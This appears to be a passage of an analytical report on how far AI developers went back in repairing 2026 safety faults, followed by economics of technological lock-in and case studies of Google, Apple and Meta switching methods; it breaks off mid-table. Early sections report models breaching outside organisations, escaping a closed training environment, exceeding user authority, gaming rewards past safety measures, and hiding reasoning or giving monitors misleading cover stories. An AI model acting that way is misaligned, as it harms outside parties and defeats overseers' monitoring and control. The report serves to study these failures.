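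OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring, which had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The system should raise an alarm within 30 minutes. If it reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the new system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

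These detectors resemble the alarms that Soares listed in 2017 and thought might require a redesign. OpenAI added them to existing networks within weeks without having to change the architecture. The speed of installation is not evidence of how much they miss.

OpenAI changed rewards and training material (depth 2) to address the fault in the models themselves. It applied its alignment techniques at more stages of training on its most capable models, improved the reward models meant to discourage unsafe behaviour, and trained models to be more honest about their actions. It also added training on situations where a model could harm an outside system. The company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which should reveal faults while shallow changes can still remove them, as in Anthropic's rollback.

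None of this delayed OpenAI by anything like the years MIRI had in mind. AFP reported that GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability had made the company more cautious, began reaching customers on 3 September. That was about six weeks after OpenAI had traced the attack. A significant number of Astra's training and evaluation workloads had still been paused on 18 August. It is not known how much sooner the model would otherwise have come out.

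### Training without the live internet

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused its frontier training and resumed it on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most eleven days. On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it now trained its frontier models without access to the live internet.

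According to an OpenAI statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), the company had already removed live internet access and built what it calls an "offline world" before the September pause. Some news reports presented this as a decision made after the pause. The September incident was an escape from the offline world. OpenAI had thus changed its method once after July, found the change incomplete, and used the second pause to strengthen it.

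In the offline world, models learn to search, browse and use applications on stored copies of web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, they still have browsers and programming tools, but the tools have no connection to real websites, and agents can communicate only where OpenAI has authorised it. This is another change of training environments (depth 2 on the scale), but it is much wider than the removal of the goblin reward because it affects every frontier environment that used the live web.

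People who knew the work had expected training without internet access to be difficult. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, includes two of their objections. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI wrote in September that training needs access to many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments. He was tired of being told to just unplug the models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that cutting the data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

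Adler was talking about a stricter measure than the one OpenAI took. OpenAI cut its models off from the live Internet but left its researchers connected. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company also kept some outside connections because certain monitoring and testing processes depend on them, and that it considers complete isolation unfeasible for now. OpenAI then used its strongest hacking models to look for weaknesses in the new arrangement, which took hundreds of billions of tokens, and fixed what they found. It took weeks to produce a version of the change that seemed good enough to resume training. The complete version may be as expensive as Adler thought.

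OpenAI says the live internet isn't necessary for training or for most evaluation. If it is wrong, its models will later turn out to work well with stored pages but badly on the live web. OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until its safeguards have improved enough to justify wider access, but Engadget points out that it hasn't said what that improvement would involve.

### Anthropic's pauses and its delayed pretraining

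Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with the first breach in April, according to Anadolu Agency. At the end of August, the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. As at OpenAI, the parts it could change quickly were the settings in which models act, a change at depth 2.

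In October, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic also began to restrict its models' internet access. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* describes a general restriction on Anthropic's newest models, while TechCentral.ie mentions only internal evaluations. If TechCentral.ie is right, Anthropic changed how it tests its models but not how it trains them.

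Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company told TechCrunch it had made this decision independently of any security incident. The company also told Axios about delays to pretraining for a recent model "to allow for more security", in the reporter's words. The two explanations are compatible if the delay was a precaution rather than a repair. Anthropic changed the starting date and the security around the run, and neither account mentions new data, a new objective or a new architecture.

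The company loses the least by pausing at this point, because it hasn't yet used the computing power and can still change anything about the run, including the parts that would later require a change at depth 5. The models that had caused trouble in July were long past that point.

### A finished model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. At the end of September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised. In November, OpenAI gave its own account of holding the model back.

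The release was so close that most of the model's capability must have been in place, which makes this the clearest example of a fault found late. OpenAI could have trained the model further, redone its post-training or gone back to pretraining. It reportedly kept the base model. If so, OpenAI seems to have traced the fault to post-training, or at least to have thought it could correct the fault there, and the repair doesn't need to go deeper than depth 3. It won't be clear whether such a repair works until OpenAI releases a model built this way and outsiders can test it.

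The fault resembles the one seen in the July attack, when models in a test also went beyond their assigned task. By late September, OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its training environments and monitoring, and it had announced more alignment training about six weeks earlier. Its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, still overstepped its limits. This doesn't prove that the measures failed, because much of the model's training may have taken place before they took effect. But it fits a pattern in these cases, in which the companies fixed the systems around a model within weeks and had more difficulty changing the model's own tendencies.

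### The dispute of November 2026

By November, some people inside Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that repairs of this kind would be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and according to these sources, many employees no longer believe that anyone can release them safely. Researchers haven't found a technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others think the companies should stop training new models entirely.

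Mills identifies two problems with how these models are developed. Reinforcement learning makes them more capable, but it also makes them better at gaming their rewards, and sometimes they can get a higher score by bypassing a safety measure. The most advanced models also write out less of their reasoning than earlier ones did. Her sources said that some hide it completely or produce a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

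Hidden reasoning could result from accidental grading, the spillover from answers to reasoning that Greenblatt suspects, or deliberate deception. Anonymous descriptions aren't enough to tell which, and each cause calls for a different repair. Better checks on the graders would deal with accidental grading, but a developer might have to rebuild much of post-training to deal with spillover. The experiments on late training provide no tested remedy for deliberate deception.

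Business Today's *Stop training new models* summarises the dispute as partly about whether to reconsider how the companies develop new models. Mills instead describes employees debating whether to release future frontier models to the public or keep them for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Reinforcement learning comes up as a source of danger, but nobody in her report proposes a replacement. The employees who want to stop training are therefore closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 position than to MIRI's earlier call for a different method.

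Two dozen sources are enough to establish that a serious dispute exists, but not how many employees are on each side. The companies replied cautiously and did not dispute the danger. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. That counts against withholding models as a solution, since it would leave the training method unchanged. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has also publicly acknowledged that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, which supports the premise that some faults are difficult to see until late.

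### Did any change reach pretraining?

The table compares the cases by how far back the developer went in repairing the model that had the fault.

| Fault | When the developer found it | What happened to the affected model | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in GPT-5.5 | The cause, after the model had begun training | OpenAI added an instruction to its prompt | None |
| Alignment mistake in Mythos Preview | Probably within days | Anthropic discarded three days of training | 1, probably with 2 |
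| Graders saw the reasoning of three Anthropic models | After the error had affected all three | No reported retraining | None reported |
| Graders saw the reasoning of several OpenAI models | After release | OpenAI reran one model's training as a test | None |
| OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face | About a week after the attack | OpenAI changed environments, monitoring and rewards for models still in training | 2 |
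| A model in training reached the internet | During reinforcement learning | OpenAI strengthened the offline environment | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority | Shortly before the planned release | OpenAI withheld it and reportedly kept the base model | Undisclosed, but 3 at most if the report is right |

Neither company disclosed a case in which it repeated pretraining because of a fault, changed an architecture for safety, or started again on different principles. The only disclosed case that affected pretraining was Anthropic's six-week delay, which came before pretraining began and so was not a response to a fault in it.

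In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler and less interpretable process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. Every repair in the table changed those techniques and left that process alone. If the employees who worry about reinforcement learning are right, a developer could in principle replace it and keep the base model (depth 3). But if the danger lies in the predictor itself, none of the 2026 changes addressed it.

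The public record fits three possible explanations for why no repair went deeper, and they have very different implications for MIRI's claim. The shallow repairs may have been sufficient, as the rollback seems to have been. Deeper repairs may have cost more than the companies would pay for an uncertain benefit. Or perhaps nobody knew what to do differently in a second pretraining run, so repeating it would have wasted the computing power.

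The record is also incomplete, and shallow changes are more likely to appear in it. Rollbacks and pauses appear in risk reports about models that companies went on to finish, but an abandoned pretraining run produces no model and so has no release document to mention it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has had failed training runs and presumes that every other developer has too. Nobody outside the companies can count these runs or say whether any failed for safety reasons.

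Some faults escape the developers as well. OpenAI had a policy against grading its models' reasoning, and Redwood had heard that people there were working hard to enforce it. The company still graded the reasoning of several models it released, and found out only after building a tool to detect this. A list of OpenAI's known faults made before then would have been shorter and made its record look better, although the models were the same.

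## What ties an organisation to the method it already uses?

None of the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 changed pretraining, and part of the reason may lie in the companies themselves. A developer that has used one method for years has hired people who know it, bought chips that suit it and written software around it. Economists and management researchers have studied such ties in other industries for decades. AI companies publish little about how they choose between methods, so applying this research to them takes some guesswork.

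### Why the familiar method keeps pulling ahead

Some technologies have increasing returns: they become more useful as more people adopt them. Users may learn from experience and improve the design, or they may benefit because others have made the same choice. A railway, for example, gains from having the same track gauge as the lines it connects to. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance events can lock an economy into one of two such technologies, even if the other is better.

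In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a numerical example of Arthur's that can easily be applied to AI. Suppose a company can use method A or method B, and each project's payoff depends on how many earlier projects used the same method. The first project is worth 10 with A and 4 with B. Every ten projects with a method add 1 to the payoff for A or 3 for B, so after thirty projects with either method, the next is worth 13. Beyond that point, B is better. But if each project leader picks the method with the higher payoff at the time, nobody ever uses B, because the first leader chooses A and A's lead over the untried B then grows.

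We can use the same numbers to work out what happens if the managers see the whole pattern and order all future projects to use B.

| Projects already done with A | Next project's payoff with A or B | Largest total loss from switching | Projects needed to recover the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 or 4 | 120 | 70 |
| 30 | 13 or 4 | 250 | 100 |
| 60 | 16 or 4 | 420 | 130 |

If the company switches after thirty projects, each of its first ten projects with B earns 4 instead of 13, a loss of 90 over the ten. The next four groups of ten lose 70, 50, 30 and 10. After those fifty projects, B earns more per project than A, but the company needs another fifty to make up the 250 lost. A company that expected to do only fifty more projects would be right to stay with A, even though B is better in the long run.

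Much of the experience gained with one AI method carries over to another, whereas the example assumes that experience with A is worthless for B. OpenAI's second Dota 2 system needed about a fifth of the computation used for the first because the team reused what it had learned. If the new method rested on different principles, less of the old knowledge would apply and the loss would be closer to the one in the table.

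An earlier version of the model, by Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, explains how a whole field can settle on one method although its members have different needs. Half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they choose one after another in random order. For someone who prefers A, that preference is worth *a* − *b*, and each earlier adopter of a method adds *r* to its payoff. If *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ people have already chosen A and B, this person chooses B anyway once

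*n*ᵦ − *n*ₐ > (*a* − *b*) / *r*

If some adopters' preference for method A over method B is worth 6, and each earlier adopter of a method adds 0.5 to its value, they will switch to B only when it leads by more than 12 adopters. After that everyone chooses B, so its lead can only grow. Which method gains such a lead depends on who happened to choose early.

In this model nobody owns either technology, nobody can wait, and nobody has to guess what others will do. Liebowitz and Margolis object that these assumptions leave out the usual ways of escaping a bad choice. Someone who owns the better technology can subsidise its first users and recover the money from later ones. They cite home video recorders. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS machines, which could record for longer, were outselling it within months of their arrival.

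Liebowitz and Margolis also ask what people knew when they made the choice. If nobody could have known that another option was better, the outcome may be regrettable, but nobody made an avoidable mistake. They count lock-in as a real failure only if someone knew, or could have known, of a feasible improvement and it still didn't happen, and they found no convincing case of this in markets. By their standard, an AI company that keeps its method because no better one exists isn't locked in. MIRI's unsuccessful search for new foundations suggests that AI companies may be in this position.

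Their objection is strong for choices within a single company. The company's managers decide for all its projects, so they can accept early losses on method B if they expect to use it long enough to recover them. The objection is weaker for the field as a whole, because anyone can use a published architecture and its inventor can't collect most of the gains. It is weakest for safety, because if method B were safer but no more capable, much of the benefit would go to people outside the company, who have no simple way to pay the company for it.

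### The reactor designed for submarines

Nuclear power is a well-known case of an industry settling on a method for reasons that had little to do with its later use. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Britain and France began with gas-cooled reactors, and Canada developed one that uses heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Cowan (1990) reports in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water came to dominate despite its reputation as the inferior technology.

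He attributes this largely to early adoption and heavy development by the United States Navy, which needed a compact reactor for submarines and cared much less about the price of electricity. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, the naval programme already had a design, and the station at Shippingport in Pennsylvania opened with a light-water reactor in 1957. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, but gained orders and experience. By the end of that decade France had decided to give up its own gas-cooled design for light water.

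Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, agrees with Cowan that factors outside the technology largely drove the choice. It notes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. It also reports that decades after the navy's decision, pressurised-water reactors, the main type of light-water reactor, lead among the plants now under construction.

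The case is weakest where it calls light water "inferior", because engineers never developed the other designs as far and nobody knows how good they would have become. Liebowitz and Margolis note that a similar claim, that electric cars would have beaten petrol cars if companies had invested in them from the start, is impossible to refute because it depends on what people would have learned from research they never did. The same is true of the claim that a more transparent kind of AI would now be as capable as deep learning if it had received the same funding.

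The case also doesn't contradict Margolis and Liebowitz's view of markets, because governments made many of the decisions. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they limit their finding to private markets and say that less is known about other settings.

The transformer has a similar history in one respect. Researchers designed it for machine translation, as Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) recall in *Should attention be all we need?*, and it then spread to images, speech and much else because it performed well. Developers didn't choose it because it was easy to inspect or correct, just as the navy didn't choose its reactor for cheap electricity. But a nuclear plant runs for decades, while an AI company replaces its leading model within a year or two and can choose a different method each time.

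### Chips and software that suit one approach

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software. She argues that neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had the main ideas by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at the many simple calculations that large networks need. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be good at them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did comparable work on a few machines with graphics chips.

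Neural networks now benefit from the same effect. Fishman and Hancox-Li note that the standard programming libraries for deep learning are essentially tools for backpropagation, the calculation used in training to determine how to adjust each weight. One alternative, the spiking network, imitates biological neurons more closely and uses much less energy because its units respond only when their inputs change. Researchers have proposed such networks since the 1990s, but few in machine learning have adopted them, in large part because they run badly on standard hardware.

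Developers neglect some ideas for reasons other than hardware. Fishman and Hancox-Li give another example from biology, in which each input to an artificial neuron would go through its own transformation before the neuron adds the inputs together. Developers could often make this change with a single line of code, but they rarely do, because they aren't trying to imitate the brain. So when a company doesn't use a supposedly safer method, outsiders can't assume that its hardware is the obstacle, because the company may not want the method enough to adopt it.

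How much hardware matters depends on the depth of the change. Developers can alter rewards, redo post-training or pretrain a transformer again on the chips they already have. A new kind of attention may need new low-level software to run fast, but DeepSeek managed that kind of conversion. Starting on different principles (depth 6) could require new chips, but only if the new method runs badly on existing ones. Hooker put the cost of developing a new generation of chip at $30–80 million and the time at two to three years. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but the time is close to MIRI's "multi-year delays".

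People specialise as well. Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that scientists who have spent years mastering a method have good reason to keep using it, even if a better one exists. Reviewers trained in the old method judge papers about the new one, and funders favour proposals backed by existing results. Mabrok's evidence is a set of episodes from the history of science, some of them contested, and he doesn't measure how long a switch takes. His argument plausibly applies to AI researchers, but their field has also changed direction quickly. According to Fishman and Hancox-Li, deep learning largely displaced other methods in language and image research around 2015, and transformers then replaced the kinds of network that had dominated both areas.

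### Teams arranged like the product

An organisation can also fail to notice that it needs a new design. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark explain this by distinguishing knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they fit together, which they call architectural knowledge. ("Architecture" here means the design of a whole product, such as a machine, not just of a neural network.) Once a design has proved itself, a company tends to give each component its own team. The teams learn what they need to tell each other and stop discussing the rest. Their architectural knowledge then becomes part of the company's habits and reporting lines, where nobody examines it.

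This works well until someone changes how the parts interact without changing the parts much. Henderson and Clark studied makers of machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. In older machines, the patterned mask touched the silicon wafer. Newer ones left a tiny gap between the two, which made the accuracy of the gap-setting mechanism crucial and changed how it had to work with the rest of the machine. Kasper Instruments, an established maker, had trouble with its own gap-based machine. Its engineers examined a successful rival from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of Kasper's, because they recognised the components but missed the new relationships between them.

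The accidental grading of chains of thought could be an example from AI. A training environment can be useful and a monitor can read the model's reasoning correctly, but if the grader also sees that reasoning, training affects what the monitor reads and makes the monitor less reliable. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let this happen.

Carelessness would also explain these events. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know which teams built the environments and the monitors, and what they told each other. Neither company has published this. OpenAI's automated search for rewards that depended on the reasoning suggests that such blind spots can be temporary, since it in effect gave the company a permanent way to monitor the connection between rewards and reasoning. The search was possible because someone had already recognised that this connection mattered.

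### Changing one thing changes the rest

Machine learning makes it harder to keep the parts of a system separate. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up the problem as "changing anything changes everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). If a model uses a hundred inputs and engineers change the meaning of one or add another, training may give all the others different weights, so the engineers can't improve one input and assume that the rest of the model will behave as before.

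A model can also become hard to change because other models depend on it. A team may take an existing model and train a second one to correct its output for a slightly different task, then a third to correct the second. Each step is quicker than building a new model. But the later models have learned to compensate for the first one's errors, so improving the first can make the whole system worse. Eventually nobody can improve one model without changing the others. Other teams may also start using a model's output without telling its owners, who then can't know what a change will break.

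The habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models spread in a similar way. It started in one optional personality, then appeared in answers that didn't use that personality, and then got into later training data. OpenAI took months to find the cause because the habit had appeared in places with no obvious connection to its source.

Sculley's paper reports engineering experience and doesn't measure how much work entanglement adds to a change. It also describes commercial prediction systems built before large language models. Entanglement is probably worse in modern post-training, since developers often use one model to write or score another's training data. But developers are also now used to retraining everything together and testing the result, which avoids some of the problems of changing one part at a time.

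### Are late repairs more expensive in software?

Many software engineers believe that mistakes cost far more to correct when found late. Barry Boehm and Victor Basili gave the usual figure in 2001, writing that fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it while planning the software. They put the ratio nearer to five for small, less critical systems. If such ratios held for AI, MIRI's claim would have a solid basis in ordinary engineering.

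In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies and colleagues tested the belief that software problems take longer to fix the later they are addressed. Using records from 171 projects carried out between 2006 and 2014, they compared the time developers spent on problems fixed soon after they were introduced with the time spent on problems left until later phases. The late repairs didn't take consistently or substantially longer.

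This is good evidence against a general law that software faults take more effort to fix the later they are found, but the projects weren't typical. They all used the Team Software Process, in which developers plan carefully, record their time and check for defects at every stage. That discipline may have kept late repairs easy, or stopped the worst faults from lasting until late in the project. Better programming tools may also have made the old figures obsolete.

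The result carries over best to the conventional software around a model, such as its training environments, graders and monitoring. OpenAI's 2026 changes to its monitoring and training environments fit this. They took weeks and weren't cheap, but their cost didn't rise anywhere near a hundredfold, which would have ruled them out.

The result is very weak evidence about faults in the weights. Developers have to remove those by training, then check everything else the training might have affected. To learn whether such repairs take more labour and computing later in development, researchers would need records from an AI company like those Menzies used, showing the stage at which each fault arose, when someone found it, and how much labour and computing the repair took. No company has published such records.

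### Knowing least when change is easiest

David Collingridge described a more general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsealed roads, so its report couldn't have helped anyone design cities to avoid traffic and pollution.

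When Anthropic delayed pretraining in 2026, it could still change its method easily, but it had no model to test and could only guess at the faults from those of earlier models. Those guesses may be good because AI developers, unlike the commission, build one model after another by similar methods and can learn from each what to expect in the next. But if a dangerous fault appears only above a certain level of capability, as MIRI expects, developers can't learn about it from earlier models, and the dilemma returns.

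Collingridge was mainly concerned with dependence outside the organisation, which exists in AI too. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then brought the old model back for paying customers within days because so many users complained. Businesses that have built products on a model have stronger reasons to object. Customers can therefore make it harder to withdraw a model or change its character. But they depend on how a model behaves and seldom know how it was made, so a company that changed its pretraining and delivered an equally useful product would probably hear few complaints.

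### Good and bad reasons to continue

A company that keeps its method may have correctly calculated that switching would cost more. Under the standard rule for equipment, as Liebowitz and Margolis give it, a firm should keep an inferior technology as long as running it costs less than buying and running the new one. The price the firm paid for the old equipment doesn't matter, because it can't get that money back.

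Suppose a company has spent $500 million on a model and needs another $100 million to finish it. A different method would produce an equally good model from scratch for $300 million. The company should finish the first model, because $100 million is less than $300 million. If testers then find a fault that would cost $250 million to repair, finishing the first model would cost $350 million, so the company should switch. A manager who refuses because "we can't throw away $500 million" commits the sunk-cost fallacy by counting money that is gone whichever method the company chooses.

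People do make this mistake. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running a company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. A competitor had just brought out a better one. When the company had already spent $9 million of a $10 million budget, 85% of those asked would spend the last million to finish the plane. When it had spent nothing on the plane and had a million left for research, only 17% would spend it on the plane. The question was hypothetical and nothing was at stake, so the answers don't show how often real managers do the same.

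The real difficulties of switching are easy to confuse with this fallacy because they also come from the past. *Disruption Costs, Learning by Doing, and Technology* (2015) cites research by Tyre and Hauptman that traces these difficulties to unfamiliar technical features, old knowledge that no longer applies, and working practices that don't fit the new technology. It also cites Clayton Christensen's evidence that some new technologies make a product worse at first. An AI company is right to consider all of this. Its researchers' skill with transformers is valuable because it will make the next transformer better, regardless of what the company paid to acquire it. The company is also right to consider the delay if a competitor would use the time.

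OpenAI was willing to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release, but it reportedly kept the base model, by far the most expensive part to replace. Keeping it made sense if the fault came from post-training, or if a new base model would probably have had the same fault. It was a mistake if OpenAI expected a new base model to be enough safer to justify the price, but kept the old one because of the money already spent on it. An outsider can't tell which is true without the company's own estimates of what each repair would cost and how likely it was to work.

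## Has any developer replaced its whole method with a product already built?

Google, Apple and Meta have abandoned AI systems that worked, or nearly worked, and built their successors by substantially different methods. Google and Meta took about nine months, and Apple about a year and a half. These times are much shorter than the "multi-year delays" MIRI expected. But all three companies were trying to make a product more capable, and they had advantages that a developer changing its method for safety would probably lack.

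### Google Translate

Google opened its translation service in 2006, and ten years later more than 500 million people used it every month. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) describes how the company replaced the system behind it. The old method, phrase-based translation, split a sentence into fragments, looked each one up in a large statistical table, then applied rules to correct the word endings and put everything in order. It translated each fragment without reference to the one before, so the results often read badly, and they had improved only slowly over the previous four years.

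The alternative was a neural network that reads the whole sentence before translating it. In September 2014, Quoc Le at Google and two academic groups published papers describing the main ideas. A year later, academic teams brought neural systems to an annual workshop on machine translation. Kyunghyun Cho, who worked on one of those systems, recalled in Communications of the ACM that for the first time Google's translations were no better than the academics'.

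Le's network didn't work well on sentences longer than about seven words. Mike Schuster, another Google researcher, took over the job of making it usable. In autumn 2015 two engineers joined him, and they needed two months just to reproduce Le's results on Google's new software. Even Le couldn't always explain what he and his colleagues had done.

In February 2016, Jeff Dean and another leader of Google's neural network group proposed to Macduff Hughes, the director of Translate, that he replace the whole system. Hughes guessed it would take three years. Dean thought they could do it by the end of the year.

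A month later they compared the two systems on English and French. The usual measure, BLEU, scores how closely a translation matches several good human ones, and researchers considered an improvement of two points outstanding. The neural system scored seven points higher than the old one. Hughes's team hadn't improved the old system by half as much in four years, and in mid-March he suspended all projects on it.

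The new system was still far too slow, taking ten seconds to translate ten words. Schuster's team grew from three people to more than thirty and got 2,000 extra graphics processors within ten days. The team also needed a new chip that Google had designed for neural networks. Dean had proposed the chip earlier, when he worked out how many machines Google would need if everyone talked to their phones for three minutes a day. If he hadn't, the team might have had to wait years for suitable hardware. Even with the chips, one engineer spent two months working out why they didn't run the model properly.

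Le and Schuster announced in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (27 September 2016) that Google's new neural system was handling all of its Chinese-to-English translation. In side-by-side tests, the system had made 55–85% fewer errors than the old system on several major language pairs, though it still dropped words and mistranslated names. By November it also translated between English and seven other languages, and Google added the rest in stages.

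The November general release came nine months after the proposal, but about 26 months after the first research papers. Users had a working service throughout because Google kept the old system running. The change was close to a start on different principles (depth 6). It was a little less drastic than replacing a program made only of hand-written rules, because the old system also relied on statistics from existing translations, so Google could train the network on text it had spent ten years collecting.

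### Apple's two versions of the new Siri

In June 2024 Apple showed a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, that could search a user's messages and emails and take actions inside apps. *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025) covers an interview in which Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, explained why customers never received it. Apple had a first version working and expected to release it by December, or the following spring at the latest. It was also planning a second version with a more unified design.

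Apple spent months improving the first version before concluding that its design was too limited. Federighi said that the company could have kept working on it, but that the result would not have met customers' expectations. According to MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why Personalized Siri Features Have Still Yet to Launch* (2025), Apple decided by spring 2025 to move entirely to the second version. Apple calls the two versions "architectures", by which it means the design of the whole assistant, including the ordinary software around its neural networks.

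Apple's executives have given different impressions of how much of the first version they threw away. In June 2025 Federighi said that the second version was not a fresh start and that the first made up about half of it. A year later Mike Rockwell, who had taken charge of Siri in 2025, said that his team "tore it to the ground", according to TechRadar (2026). The plan may have changed in between. Their incentives also differed, since in 2025 Apple had to reassure people that it hadn't wasted a year, and in 2026 it had a new product to promote. Apple probably kept some of the first version, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

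Apple also changed the source of its language models. On 12 January, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement that the next Apple Foundation Models, which power Siri and other features, would build on Google's Gemini models (Google, 2026). Apple had concluded that Google's technology was the most capable foundation available. It kept its privacy arrangements, under which the models run on customers' devices or on Apple's private cloud system. Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reports that Federighi later said Apple used none of the models Google provides to Google's own customers.

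Apple (2026) announced "an entirely new version of Siri" on 8 June and gave it to developers the same day. The public got it in the autumn with iOS 27, about a year and a half after the decision to change and more than two years after the first demonstration.

Early opinions of the new Siri differ. Financial Express' *I tried the new Siri AI on my iPhone and MacBook* (2026) reports that it handled complex, multi-step questions well and that the reviewer no longer felt the need to open a browser. RBC-Ukraine's *Масштабний збій Siri в iOS 27*, citing Macworld, reports that it is still officially a beta and often loses its connection and, with it, the conversation.

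For the language models, this was in effect a change at depth 5, except that Apple could build on Google's work instead of doing everything itself. The joint statement doesn't include a price.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google*, developers were unimpressed, and some people accused the company of gaming benchmarks. A Meta executive denied at the time that the company had trained its models on test questions.

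That June, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and put Alexandr Wang in charge. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, the data company Wang had run, according to Fortune (2026). That money also bought a stake in a business, so it is not the cost of the new method. Fortune adds that the reorganisation left staff feeling "whiplashed".

The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Arab News' *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that it had "rebuilt our AI stack from the ground up" over nine months. The rebuild included the model's architecture, training procedure and data selection. Constellation Research's *Meta releases Muse Spark model, aims to get back into LLM race* adds that Meta rebuilt its pretraining software and methods. The change is at depth 5 rather than depth 6 because Meta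 still pretrained a large neural network and then applied reinforcement learning. It is unclear how much of Llama's data and code Meta reused.

Meta claims, according to Fortune, that the new method reaches the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. If so, Meta began to recover its investment in the new method with the first model. But the figure comes from Meta's own announcement, which was meant to show that an expensive reorganisation had worked. Meta also describes Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which it checks the method on each generation before training a larger model. It therefore didn't have to use an untried method for its largest training run.

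### What xAI has announced

On 12 March 2026, Elon Musk wrote that his company xAI "was not built right first time around" and that it was rebuilding "from the foundations up". Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports that xAI had merged with SpaceX, another of his companies, a month earlier. According to Electrek's *Musk admits xAI ‘not built right’* (2026), Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI about six weeks before Musk's statement.

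Musk had already admitted that xAI's Grok models were behind their competitors at programming. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* reports that he aimed to close the gap by mid-2026 and had hired two senior people from Cursor, which makes programming tools. Only two of his eleven co-founders remained. These changes in staff and management don't establish that xAI trains its models differently. The case shows that a founder can publicly reject his company's first attempt, but not how long a change of training method takes.

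### How the cases compare

| Company | What changed | Depth | Time from decision to release | What the company kept | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Phrase-based translation to a neural network | 6, or nearly | About 9 months, after 17 months of research | Ten years of text, and the old service during the change | 2,000 extra processors and a new kind of chip |
| Apple | The design of Siri and the models behind it | 5 for the models | About 18 months | Part of the first version, and its privacy system | Undisclosed |
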